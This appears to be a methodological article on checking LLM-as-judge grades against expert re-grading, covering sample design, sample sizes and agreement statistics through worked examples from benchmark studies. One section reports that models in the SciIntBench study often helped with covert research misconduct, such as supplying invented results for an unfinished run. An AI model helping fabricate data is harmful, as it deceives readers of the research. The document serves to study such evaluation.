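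*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites Kim and colleagues' comparison of more than 350 models, in which the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even across companies. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Voting can cancel out one judge's preference, but not a belief or taste that most of the judges share.

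People or models can also write answers that exploit a judge's weakness instead of answering the question well. Judges that share the weakness may then agree on the wrong grade.

Disagreement between judges is a good reason to ask a person to check the grade, but judges can agree on a wrong grade. To catch these shared errors, the developer also needs to give people a random sample of the answers on which the judges agree.

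## Designing an expert re-grading study

The same judge can look better or worse depending on which answers the experts regrade, what they see beside each answer and how the researchers settle disagreements. The table lists these decisions in the order researchers need to make them.

| Step | What the researchers do | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim | Write down which conclusion the judge's grades have to support | Checking one thing and concluding another |
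| Choose the answers | Draw them by chance from every model and kind of question the claim covers | A sample that is easier or harder than the benchmark |
| Choose the experts | Find people who can tell right answers from wrong ones and have no stake in the result | Experts who miss the same mistakes as the judge, or who hope it does well |
| Decide what they see | Show them what the judge saw, but not its grade or the model's name | Copying the judge, or favouring a well-known model |
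| Grade independently | Have at least two people grade each answer without conferring | Taking one person's habits for the correct standard |
| Adjudicate | Bring in a further expert, or have the graders discuss the answer | Blaming the judge for an expert's slip |
| Keep both sets of grades | Store the first grades as well as the final ones | Making the experts look more unanimous than they were |

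### The QuArch study

Prakash, Cheng and colleagues (2026) carried out most of these steps in *QUARCH*. QuArch is a benchmark of 2,671 questions about computer architecture (the design of processors, memory and the connections between them). Of these, 1,124 require free-form answers, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking grades against a reference answer.

The researchers drew 100 of the free-form questions at random and collected one answer to each from ten models. Some of the models cannot read images and so could not answer every question, which left 925 answers. Two experts, from a group of eleven in computer architecture and hardware design, graded each answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The researchers counted "partially correct" as incorrect, as they do with the judge's grades. If the two experts then disagreed, a third decided, which happened 84 times. The experts produced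 1,934 grades in all, or about 176 each.

| | Experts: correct | Experts: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 453 | 47 |
| **Judge: incorrect** | 51 | 374 |

The judge matched the experts' consensus on 827 answers, or 89.4%. The first two experts matched each other on 841, or 90.9%. The paper's introduction gives 85.5% and 90.75% instead, without explaining the difference. The judge's two kinds of error almost cancel out in the average score, which is 54.1% by the judge's grades and 54.5% by the experts'.

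The study tested a slightly different judge from the one that produces the benchmark's scores. Normally the judge grades an answer up to three times and the majority verdict counts, but the expert comparison used single verdicts because the model was no longer available on the researchers' cloud service. Across 65,659 responses, the judge's first two verdicts differed 11% of the time, so the majority verdict would probably have matched the experts slightly more often than the 89.4% measured. In another study, a similar mismatch could overstate agreement, so it is safer to save the grades the benchmark reports and have experts check those.

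### Comparing 89.4% with 90.9%

The 90.9% figure is the agreement between individual experts, whereas the 89.4% figure is the judge's agreement with a consensus, which is usually easier to match than a single expert's grades. Prakash and colleagues nevertheless consider the two figures comparable and conclude that the judge is well suited to grading the benchmark.

The experts can also be compared with the consensus. Whenever the first two disagreed, the third vote left one of them in the minority, so 84 of the 1,850 initial grades (4.5%) differ from the consensus. The judge differs from it on 10.6% of answers, more than twice as often. This comparison is unfair to the judge, because each expert's own vote helps form the consensus.

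The fairest comparison is between the judge and one expert at a time, and the published counts nearly determine it. When the first two experts agreed, matching either of them is the same as matching the consensus. When they disagreed, the judge necessarily matched exactly one of them, which counts as half. If the judge sided with the consensus on *s* of the 84 split answers, its average agreement with a single expert is

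(827 − s + 42) / 925.

If the judge sided with the consensus on half of the 84 answers where one expert was outvoted, s is 42 and the agreement is 89.4%. If it did so on all 84, the agreement is 84.9%. So unless the judge tended to side with the outvoted expert, it agrees with an individual expert on 84.9% to 89.4% of answers, while two experts agree on 90.9%. The judge is probably slightly less reliable than an expert.

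### Starting from the claim

Whether an automatic judge is good enough depends on the conclusion being drawn. Errors in opposite directions do little harm if the claim is that the average score is right to within three points. To support a claim that one model beats another, experts need to re-grade answers from both models.

The QuArch sample suits the first kind of claim better than the second. Its ten models were among the leading models in September 2025, but the published results also include newer ones. GPT-5.2 leads on the harder questions with 73.2%, and Gemini 3 Flash scores 71.9%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, GPT-5.2 scores 79.4% and Gemini 3 Flash scores 79.8%, which reverses their order. The experts didn't grade answers from either model, so their grades can't show which order is right.

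*NOEVERA* (Guha Neogi, Mastorakis and colleagues, 2026) has a similar gap in its human check. The paper presents an assistant that helps engineers run language models efficiently, and uses two automatic judges to score answers from the assistant and competing systems. Two systems researchers regraded 36 answers, 18 from the assistant and 18 from a competitor, produced when both systems had access to a simulator. Their scores agreed fairly well with the automatic ones, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77. But the main comparison that relied on the judges was between versions without the simulator, whose scores differed by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers regraded no answers from those versions. Their regrading is some evidence that the judges can apply the scoring guide, but much weaker evidence that the 0.08 difference is real.

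Knight and colleagues chose part of their sample to suit the claim they were testing. Their study of LongMemEval tested whether a chat assistant could use less text by filtering out old conversation passages that looked irrelevant to the question. They set the filter's cutoff using passages that, according to the judge's grades, had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The cutoff depended on the few such passages with the lowest relevance scores, so a few wrong grades could change it.

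A random sample would have contained few of those grades, so the researchers had people check 27 answers that were relevant to the cutoff, as well as a random sample. The people disagreed with the judge on some of them. But when the researchers recalculated the cutoff with the human grades, their main filter changed at most two of the 75 prompts, compared with one before, so the conclusion that the filter saved almost nothing still held.

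### Random, stratified and targeted samples

In a simple random sample, every answer is equally likely to be chosen, so the agreement rate in the sample is a fair estimate of the rate for all answers. In a stratified sample, researchers divide the answers into groups and draw a set number at random from each. In a targeted sample, they pick answers for a reason, for example because two judges disagreed about them.

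Knight and colleagues combined random and targeted selection. From 877 answers, they drew 100 at random, then added all five that the automatic grading had left unresolved and the 27 that could affect the cutoff. Seven answers belonged to more than one group, so the packet contained 125. The first grader and the judge agreed on 92.9% of the random sample and 86.6% of the whole packet, counting only answers that both had marked as correct or incorrect.

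The figure is lower because the packet includes extra answers that the researchers chose for being doubtful or influential, so it does not describe the judge's usual performance. The counts imply that the first grader and the judge agreed on only 12 of the 21 extra answers.

To estimate agreement for the whole set from a mixed sample, one has to weight each group by its share of all the answers:

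overall agreement = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × (agreement within the group).

The targeted groups make up as many as 32 of the 125 answers in the packet, or 25.6%, but only 3.65% of all 877. Suppose the first grader and the judge agreed on 65% of the targeted answers and 94% of the others. These two rates, chosen for illustration, reproduce both published figures:

- packet: 0.256 × 65% + 0.744 × 94% = 86.6%
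- all answers: 0.0365 × 65% + 0.9635 × 94% = 92.9%

Researchers can also plan for weighting from the start. Suppose a benchmark is so hard that the judge passes only 250 of 5,000 answers. A random sample of 200 would contain about ten passes, too few to show how often a pass is wrong. The researchers could instead draw 100 passes and 100 fails. If the experts overturn 20 of the passes and two of the fails, the raw error rate in the sample is 11%, but the weighted rate is

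0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.9%.

Weighting makes the overall estimate less stable. Each failed answer in this sample represents 47.5 answers in the benchmark, so one more overturned fail would raise the estimate by almost one point. Weighting also requires a record of how each answer entered the sample, and it cannot correct for answers that had no chance of selection.

### What strata can reveal

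Breaking results down by stratum can reveal a bad figure that a good overall one hides. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether models refuse to help with research misconduct. Each of its 270 scenarios has four versions that ask for something improper, with varying openness, and a benign version that asks for something legitimate. GPT-5.5 judged whether each response complied or refused.

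Three people independently labelled 1,000 of the responses, 200 for each version. The researchers also balanced the sample across models, scientific fields, kinds of misconduct and the user's intent. Three of the responses were failed outputs, which left 997.

| Version of the request | All three people agreed | Judge matched their majority |
|---|---|---|
| Most Overt | 79.5% | 87.5% |
| Overt | 92.5% | 93.0% |
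| Covert | 77.2% | 77.7% |
| Most Covert | 94.0% | 96.5% |
| Benign | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| All | 88.3% | 90.8% |

The overall agreement rate of 90.8% needs no weighting, because each version makes up a fifth of both the benchmark and the sample. But it would mislead anyone interested in the Covert prompts, where the judge and the human graders disagreed on more than one response in five. A random sample of 100 would have included only about 20 responses to Covert prompts.

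Responses to the Most Covert requests, which were the best disguised, were not the hardest to grade, probably because of how the researchers made the prompts. People wrote the Most Overt and Covert versions, and the model Claude Fable 5 was instructed to make them more action-oriented, which produced the Overt and Most Covert versions. In one scenario, a researcher's training run has stopped five rounds early. The Covert version asks how to write up the result so that the unfinished run does not weaken the story. The Most Covert version asks for the last row of the results table as if the run had finished. A response to the Most Covert version either supplies the invented numbers or doesn't, while a response to the Covert version can warn against deception and still help with it.

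People largely confirmed the grades behind the finding that models refused only 28.3% of Most Covert requests. The 45.4% refusal rate for Covert requests is less certain, and the published agreement rates don't show whether the judge was too strict or too lenient.

Cohen's kappa for the whole sample, 0.857, also makes the judge look better than it does on the Covert prompts alone, where kappa is 0.545. Pooling the versions raises kappa partly because the benign prompts have their own pair of labels, "helpful compliance" and "false refusal". The judge can't confuse these with the labels for improper requests, so including them makes the calculation underestimate chance agreement.

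### How many answers to grade

If the judge and the experts agree on a share p of n independently chosen answers, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

At 90% agreement, 200 answers give a margin of about 4 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers.

| Answers graded | Margin at 90% agreement |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±8.3 points |
| 100 | ±5.9 points |
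| 200 | ±4.2 points |
| 800 | ±2.1 points |

Comparing the judge's error rates on two models takes many more. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers from each model.

| Judge's error rate on model A | On model B | Answers needed from each model |
|---|---|---|
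| 10% | 12% | about 3,840 |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 10% | 25% | about 100 |

By this calculation, QuArch's sample of 100 or fewer answers per model can reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 10% versus 25%.

The sample shrinks further when only some of the answers count. Prakash and colleagues checked whether judges wrongly pass their own answers, which can happen only on answers that the experts failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking passed 3 of 45 such answers of its own (6.7%, with a 95% range of roughly 1% to 18%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 8 of 28 (28.6%, with a range of roughly 13% to 49%). Gemini may well be more biased, but the ranges overlap, and a few different verdicts would change the comparison.

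All these formulas assume that each answer provides separate information. Answers to the same question often don't, because an ambiguous question or a faulty key can mislead the judge about all of them. In the LongMemEval study, a single question accounted for five of the disagreements between people and the judge. If there are m answers per question, and grading errors on the same question have a correlation of r, the required sample grows by a factor of

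1 + (m − 1) × r.

QuArch has about 9.25 answers per question. The paper does not report r, but if it were 0.1, the factor would be about 1.8. The 925 answers would then be worth about 507 independent ones, and the margin around 89.4% would widen from 2.0 to 2.7 points. A study comparing two models, with three answers per question from each model and an r of 0.3, would need about 1,090 answers per model instead of 680.

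Spreading the same number of answers over more questions avoids this loss but takes the experts more time, since they have to understand each new question before grading its answers. When comparing two models, it also helps if both answer the same questions, because a confusing question then tends to affect both error rates, and much of its effect cancels out in the difference.

When answers are related, researchers can estimate the margin by resampling, which means repeatedly drawing whole questions at random, with all their answers, and seeing how much the result varies. Guha Neogi and colleagues resampled tasks, then resampled the repeated runs within each task. In one experiment, all the relevant follow-up questions came from eight investigations, so they resampled the investigations instead of treating every follow-up as independent.

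### Experts, non-experts and authors

Whether graders need expertise depends on what they have to decide once they have the reference answer. One QuArch question asks, for each of three matrices, how many other elements a program uses before it returns to the same element. The reference answer is K for the first matrix, N × K for the second and 1 for the third. Anyone who knows basic algebra can see that a response of N, M and K is wrong.

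Another question asks whether a certain way of dividing a cache, a small fast memory, among 32 programs is worth using. The answer in the key is no, because the overhead would probably outweigh the benefit. If a model also answers no but for a different reason, only someone who knows cache design can tell whether that reason is sound. The same applies to questions that ask for a short program, since a correct program may look nothing like the one in the key.

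Non-experts are enough when the answer key is reliable and the task is to recognise the same name, number or expression in another form. A pilot of perhaps 100 answers can test whether non-experts agree with experts about as often as the experts agree with each other. If they do, they can grade most of the remaining answers and pass any they are unsure about to the experts. Non-experts are unsuitable when the key itself may be wrong, because they would repeat its errors just as the automatic judge does.

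The people who built a benchmark often know its subject best, but they may want the judge to do well, and they may read an unclear rubric as saying what they meant. Okumura (2026) was the only human grader in his own study, *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, which tested whether four models warn that a correlation does not prove a cause. Claude Opus 4.7 scored all 480 responses from 0 to 3, and a response counted as cautious if it scored at least 2. Okumura, an econometrician, then scored 50 of them without seeing the judge's scores, and the two agreed on 90%.

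All 50 responses were answers to requests for business advice written by Claude Opus 4.7, which was also the judge. The judge rated only 18% of that model's answers to such requests as cautious, so the sample probably contained about nine cautious answers. The check therefore provides little evidence about whether the judge can recognise caution, or whether it treats other companies' models the same way. With only one human grader, readers also can't tell whether a disagreement was the judge's mistake or his.

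Even so, these weaknesses hardly affect Okumura's main result. Each model was cautious in at least 91.7% of its responses when prompted for an academic examination of the data, but in at most 18.3% when prompted for business advice. A judge would have to be very inaccurate to produce a gap that large by mistake. The same check would be far too weak to rank the four models, whose rates of caution for business advice ranged only from 6.7% to 18.3%.

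### What the graders see

An expert who sees the judge's grade only has to decide whether it is acceptable, not work out what the grade should be. In the calculus study by Yu and colleagues, reviewers rejected only about 11% of the AI's evaluations, yet two people who scored answers themselves gave identical scores on only about 45% of them. Part of this gap exists because a reviewer can reasonably accept a score slightly different from their own. A study should not present how often experts accept the judge's grades as how often they would have given the same grades.

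Researchers can easily remove the model's name from a file, but a response may still identify the model by mentioning its developer or using a distinctive layout. They can delete such mentions, but changing the layout might change the grade. Mixing all the models' answers in random order also helps, because a grader who becomes stricter or more tired over the day then affects every model's grades about equally.

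Knight and colleagues also hid from the graders why each answer was selected. They shuffled the random and targeted answers into one packet, and the graders saw the question, reference answer, response and rubric. A grader who knew that an answer had been chosen because it was doubtful might have looked harder for a fault.

If the study measures how well the judge applies the reference answers, experts need to see those answers and the judge's instructions. If it measures whether the scores reflect correct answers, some experts should first solve the questions without seeing the reference answers. Otherwise, when a reference answer is wrong, the experts and the judge may both follow it, and their agreement won't reveal the error.

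Graders need a way to express doubt. Knight and colleagues allowed "unsure" as well as "correct" and "incorrect", and a study can also collect every grade an expert finds defensible. Researchers who leave out unsure cases need to report how many there were, because those cases are likely to be the hardest. They should do the same for cases where a judge returns no usable verdict. In the SciIntBench study, Claude Opus 4.7, the second judge, matched the human majority on 91.5% of responses, slightly more than GPT-5.5, but gave valid verdicts on only 973 of the 997.

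### Adjudication and the first grades

QuArch settled disagreements with a third vote, while the two LongMemEval graders discussed theirs. A vote is quick and keeps the graders independent, but it doesn't show why they disagreed. Discussion can reveal a sentence one grader missed or a gap in the rubric, but the more confident grader may prevail. The LongMemEval graders discussed all 22 answers on which their first grades differed, still without seeing the judge's grades. On the random sample, their final grades matched the judge's in 92 of 99 cases. In six of the other seven, the human graders were stricter than the judge.

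Adjudicating only the answers on which the experts and the judge disagree saves time but biases the result in the judge's favour. Suppose an expert and the judge agree on 180 of 200 answers, and a second expert reviews the other 20 and agrees with the judge on eight. The agreement rate rises from 90% to 94%. It could not have fallen, because nobody rechecked the 180 answers, and the first expert and the judge may have made the same mistakes on some of them. To avoid this bias, researchers can adjudicate every answer on which two experts disagree, regardless of the judge's grade, and recheck a random sample of the answers on which both experts and the judge agree.

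The final grades, set after the two graders had settled their differences, are the better standard for measuring the judge's errors, but only the first grades show how far independent experts agree. On the random LongMemEval sample, the graders' first grades matched in 89 of 96 definite comparisons, or 92.7%. Knight and colleagues published both this result and the judge's agreement with the final grades, which was about as high at 92.9%. As with QuArch, the judge's figure comes from comparison with a settled standard, while the graders' figure comes from comparing two individuals. Because the first grades are also available, readers can make the fairer comparison between the judge and each grader. The judge agreed with one grader on 92.9% of the random sample and with the other on 90.6%.

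## Measuring agreement between judge and experts

After people regrade a sample, researchers summarize the two sets of grades in a few numbers, and the same judge can look excellent or mediocre depending on which numbers they choose. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) provides an example small enough to work through by hand. It introduces a benchmark on South Korean fire-safety law that includes 876 questions people sent to a government petition portal, with the National Fire Agency's official replies as reference answers. GPT-4o graded answers as correct or incorrect, and two of the researchers checked its grades on answers that GPT-4o had written itself.

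| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| **Judge: incorrect** | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| **Total** | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The two researchers were not legal specialists. Chae and colleagues argue that this was no obstacle because the researchers had the official reply and the relevant statutes in front of them and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88. That agreement shows they read the replies the same way, but not that a fire-safety lawyer would have agreed with them. The paper also doesn't give the number of answers behind these percentages, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

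### Percent agreement, sensitivity and specificity

Percent agreement is the sum of the two cells where the graders match:

61.2% + 27.1% = 88.3%.

This figure doesn't show the direction of the errors. The judge failed and the humans passed 10.8% of the answers, while the reverse happened for only 0.9%. These errors hardly cancel out, so GPT-4o scores 62.1% by the judge's grades and 72.0% by the humans'. The QuArch judge had almost the same agreement rate, but its two kinds of error nearly cancelled out.

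High agreement doesn't rule out a distorted score. In *Judging the Judges*, which predates the 2026 paper of the same name about answer length, Thakur and colleagues compared 13 judges with human graders on trivia questions. Some judges agreed with the human graders on more than 90% of answers but still gave a model a score more than 10 points away from the human score.

Two separate rates show the direction. Taking the human grades as correct,

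sensitivity = correct answers the judge passes / all correct answers = 61.2 / 72.0 = 0.85

specificity = incorrect answers the judge fails / all incorrect answers = 27.1 / 28.0 = 0.97.

The judge passes 85% of correct answers and about 3% of incorrect ones. Since 72.0% of the answers are correct, this gives a score of 62.1%. One way to correct such a score is to use the two pass rates to solve for the true share of correct answers.

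*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 0.91, because it gives rare wrong answers as much weight as common right ones. But the average again doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too generous. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.85 would also get 0.91, but would tend to be too generous instead of too strict.

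The judge is prompted to decide whether an answer is factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive" compared with the official reply, which leaves it a lot of discretion. Chae and colleagues give two explanations for the judge's strictness: it failed accurate answers that were not specific enough, and it failed answers that were more specific than a short official reply. Grading the second kind of answer requires knowing whether the extra detail is legally correct. If the two researchers accepted some details that were wrong, part of the 10.8% is their error and the judge's true sensitivity is higher than 0.85.

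### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects percent agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the two would match if each kept its own pass rate but handed out its grades at random. In the legal study, both would pass an answer with a probability of 0.621 × 0.720 = 0.447, and both would fail it with a probability of 0.379 × 0.280 = 0.106. Chance agreement is therefore 0.553, and

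kappa = (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) = 0.74.

Landis and Koch (1977) label any kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement, and *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) repeats their labels. Here the agreement is "substantial", but the score is 9.9 points too low.

Kappa also doesn't show the direction of the errors. If the judge had wrongly passed 10.8% and wrongly failed 0.9%, kappa would be the same. It is even very slightly higher when the errors are one-sided. If the 11.7% of disagreements were split evenly, so that the judge's score was right, kappa would fall from 0.738 to 0.735, because the two pass rates would then be equal and chance agreement a little higher. Scott's pi uses the average of the two pass rates for both graders, so it is 0.735 in either case. Thakur and colleagues used Cohen's kappa in an early version of their paper and replaced it with Scott's pi.

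### When nearly all answers are correct

Kappa also depends on the proportion of correct answers. In this invented example, one judge grades three sets of 1,000 answers, with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity on each set.

| Correct answers in the set | Rightly passed | Wrongly failed | Rightly failed | Wrongly passed | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 475 | 25 | 95% | 0.90 |
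| 900 | 855 | 45 | 95 | 5 | 95% | 0.76 |
| 980 | 931 | 49 | 19 | 1 | 95% | 0.41 |

The judge is equally good in all three rows, but its kappa falls by more than half. In the last set, chance agreement is 91%, which leaves little room to do better than chance.

This happened in the Danish part of *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), where three people gave each benchmark question one of two labels. All three agreed on 84% of the questions, but Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two graders, was only 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero. Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement is much less sensitive to a lopsided mix, was 0.88. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports AC1, plain agreement and PABAK instead of kappa. With two grades, PABAK is twice the agreement rate, minus 1, so it would be 0.90 in every row above.

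The low kappa does reflect real problems, however. In the last set, the judge fails 68 answers, 49 of which are correct. Anyone who used its verdicts to collect examples of a model's mistakes would collect mostly correct answers, and the model would score 93.2% instead of 98%. Neither problem is apparent from AC1 or PABAK. Publishing all four counts is better than choosing one coefficient, because readers can then calculate any of them.

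Comparing kappas from different benchmarks is risky for the same reason. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median kappa of 0.78 across ten studies, but a judge with 0.78 on one set of answers may be no better than a judge with 0.59 on another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) uses "kappa deflation", the difference between agreement and kappa, to indicate how much agreement overstates a judge's quality. In the invented example, this difference grows from 0.05 to 0.54 while the judge stays the same.

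### Marks on a scale

When a scale has more than two marks, a judge's score can be close to the expert's without matching it. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026) had a judge score answers to beginners' programming questions from 0 to 5, based on how many of the teaching points in an expert's answer each one covered. The judge gave the same score as the expert in 55% of cases and was within one point in 92%.

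Both figures are fair, but the second is less impressive than it sounds. On a six-mark scale, two graders who picked marks at random would be within one point of each other 44% of the time. One-point errors can also shift the average if they go in the same direction. About 37% of the judge's scores were off by exactly one point, and if all of those were too high, they alone would raise the average by 0.37 points, or 7% of the scale.

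Weighted kappa takes the size of each error into account. In its linear form,

weighted kappa = 1 − (average distance between the two graders' marks) / (average distance expected by chance),

where the chance figure comes from pairing the two graders' marks at random. Van Mullem and colleagues report 0.655, so the judge's marks were on average about a third as far from the expert's as random pairing would put them. The quadratic form, used in the olympiad study with planted errors, squares each distance first. A single mark that is three points off then counts as much as nine marks that are one point off. The choice can change which of two judges looks better, so a kappa for ordered marks means little unless the paper names the weights.

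The 0.655 may also be too favourable. Van Mullem and colleagues had already used the same 100 answers to refine the judge's prompt, and only one expert scored them, so there is no agreement between experts to compare the figure with. Half the answers were padded with filler and half were short and incomplete, so they may not resemble the answers the judge grades in use.

### More than two graders

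Researchers can use Krippendorff's alpha even when some graders skipped some answers:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

Researchers choose a measure of disagreement to suit the marks, counting any mismatch for pass or fail and using the distance between marks for a scale. They estimate chance disagreement by pooling all the graders' marks. When two graders pass or fail many answers, alpha is almost equal to Scott's pi, so the legal study's alpha would be about 0.74.

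A single alpha for a whole panel does not show which raters disagree. If researchers calculate one alpha for three experts and a judge, three of the six pairs contain only experts, and strong agreement in those pairs can keep alpha high even when the judge is poor. Researchers therefore need to compare the judge with each expert separately.

For numerical marks, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which divides the variance of the marks into parts:

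ICC = V(answers) / (V(answers) + V(graders) + V(rest)).

V(answers) comes from real differences between answers, V(graders) from some graders being stricter overall than others, and V(rest) from everything else. Some versions leave out V(graders). Those versions don't penalize a judge that takes ten points off every answer, so a paper has to specify which version it used.

The ICC also rises when the answers differ more. Suppose the two grader terms add up to 100, so a mark is typically off by 10 points on a 100-point scale. If the answers have a variance of 400, the ICC is 0.80. If their variance is only 100, the ICC is 0.50, although the graders are just as precise.

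Another version of the coefficient measures the reliability of several graders' average mark, and divides the two grader terms by the number of graders. Nagl and colleagues report 0.84 for their panel of German legal reviewers, which, with three reviews per solution, corresponds to about 0.64 for a single reviewer. Comparing a judge's single mark with 0.84 would therefore hold the judge to a higher standard than a single reviewer.

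### Correlation

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of marks follow a straight line. It ignores a constant shift or a change of scale. If experts give four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8 and a judge gives them 5, 6, 7 and 8, the correlation is a perfect 1, although three of the four marks are wrong and the judge's marks are half as far apart. For pass-or-fail grades, a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. In the legal study the correlation is 0.76, which barely reflects the judge's ten-point strictness.

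*Judge's Verdict* (2025) shows that a judge can correlate well with human scores without reaching human-like agreement. Of 54 judges, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also reached human-like agreement when the researchers compared Cohen's kappas.

Many papers instead correlate each model's average mark from the judge with its average from experts. If the judge's errors are independent of the experts' marks,

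correlation = √(V(experts) / (V(experts) + V(errors))),

where V(experts) is the variance of the expert marks or averages and V(errors) is the variance of the judge's errors in them. Suppose the judge is typically off by 25 points out of 100, the answers of any one model vary by 20 points (standard deviation), and the models' true averages vary by 10.

| What is correlated | V(experts) | V(errors) | Correlation |
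|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 500 | 625 | 0.67 |
| Averages over 100 answers per model | 104 | 6.25 | 0.97 |
| The same averages, if the models' true averages vary by only 2 points | 8 | 6.25 | 0.75 |

The judge is equally inaccurate in all three rows. As with IMO-ProofBench, averaging hides most of the errors on individual answers, which raises the correlation to 0.97. The correlation drops to 0.75 when the models are close together, as leading models often are.

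In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, judges' ratings of how guarded a response was correlated with people's at 0.60 on single responses but 0.78 on model averages. In an extreme case reported by Thakur and colleagues, a program that only checked whether a response contained the reference answer had a Scott's pi of 0.64 with human graders. Its errors were consistent enough that it still ranked the nine models almost exactly as the human graders did, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

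An automatic judge's score for one model can still be wrong even when its average scores correlate well with those of human graders. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) uses questions from Japan's national school tests. On the free-response science questions, human and GPT-4o scores had a correlation of 0.90 across models, yet human graders gave GPT-5 75% and GPT-4o gave it 50%. With only ten such questions, that gap comes from two or three answers.

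### The alternative annotator test

None of these statistics establishes whether a judge is good enough to replace an expert. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduced a yes-or-no test for this, which the BenGER study used.

1. At least three experts grade the same answers. Between 50 and 100 answers are usually enough.
2. The researchers leave one expert out. For each answer, they calculate what share of the remaining experts gave the same grade as the judge, and what share gave the same grade as the expert they left out. For marks on a scale, they use the distance from the remaining experts' marks instead.
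3. They count the answers on which the judge did at least as well as the left-out expert, and the answers on which the expert did at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. They subtract a cost margin from the expert's share, because a judge is cheaper and faster. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. If the judge's share is significantly larger than what remains, the judge wins against that expert.
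5. They repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests, and count the wins. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

The legal study had too few graders for this, but its error rate shows how the test behaves. Suppose three experts agree with one another on all of 100 answers, and the judge differs from them on 12. Whichever expert the researchers leave out, that expert does at least as well as the judge on all 100 answers, and the judge does at least as well as the expert on 88. The expert leads by 0.12. The test statistic is

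t = (lead − margin) / (s / √n) = (0.12 − 0.20) / (0.327 / √100) = −2.45,

where s is the standard deviation of the difference over the n answers. The probability of a result this favourable to the judge, if the expert's true lead were 0.20, is about 0.008. The judge therefore wins against all three experts and passes, although it was worse than each of them on 12 answers and better on none. If 11 of the 12 errors were correct answers that it failed, it would lower the model's score by about ten points.

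Passing means that the judge is probably not worse than a typical expert by more than the margin. With a margin of 0.15, the same judge would lose to all three experts. Calderon and colleagues tested a range of margins on ten datasets and found that nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with margins above 0.3, and almost none passed with margins below 0.05. The researchers accept any margin that can be justified, including by how serious a wrong grade would be. Their rule of thumb allows the widest margin when the graders are most expert. This makes sense for saving money, but less sense for a benchmark whose leading models are two points apart.

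Lopsided grades can distort the results of this test too. In one dataset, experts rated how consistent summaries were with their source and gave the top mark of 5 in 89% of cases. The small model Mistral 7B also gave mostly fives and passed, while stronger models gave a 5 about 30% of the time and failed. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare marks more weight, and advise testing each quality separately.

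Calderon and colleagues prove that when grades are categories, the best possible judge under this test always gives the experts' most common grade. A judge that shares a minority reading, such as examiner A's in the Thai bar exam, is therefore at a disadvantage.

BenGER's sample was too small to give a conclusive result. The 95% range for the share of reviewers its judge won against ran from 15% to 95%.

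*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a successor that doesn't need the same experts to grade every answer. It repeatedly draws three human grades per answer, replaces one with the judge's, and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, the test allows disagreement to grow by at most 10%. The judge in the example above would fail because the experts there never disagree, which leaves no room for an increase.

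This margin grows as the experts' own agreement falls. In simulations, a judge that graded at random began to pass once human alpha dropped below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Above that level, there is some evidence that passing reflects accuracy. On CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs whose true labels are known, people were right 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. However, naming what is in a photograph is much simpler than grading an essay.

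Whichever version researchers use, the result applies only to the panel they compared the judge with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of two panels. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts, depending on which quality they rated, and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' average scores were reliable, so they were not just guessing, but the experts' scores predicted those averages no better than the judge's scores did.

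### Experts as a yardstick

A kappa of 0.74 is hard to interpret alone, so researchers usually compare it with the agreement between two experts on the same answers. The comparison accounts for how difficult and lopsided the sample is, because both affect the experts' agreement too. In the legal study, the two researchers' kappa of 0.88 suggests the judge's 0.74 left room for improvement.

Agreement between a judge and experts can be compared with agreement among experts only if both are measured the same way. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), which rates the quality of scientific figures, an AI system came within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while two people came within one point of each other only 71.5% of the time. The paper warns against reading this as superhuman grading, since the AI system was compared with an average and the people were compared with each other.

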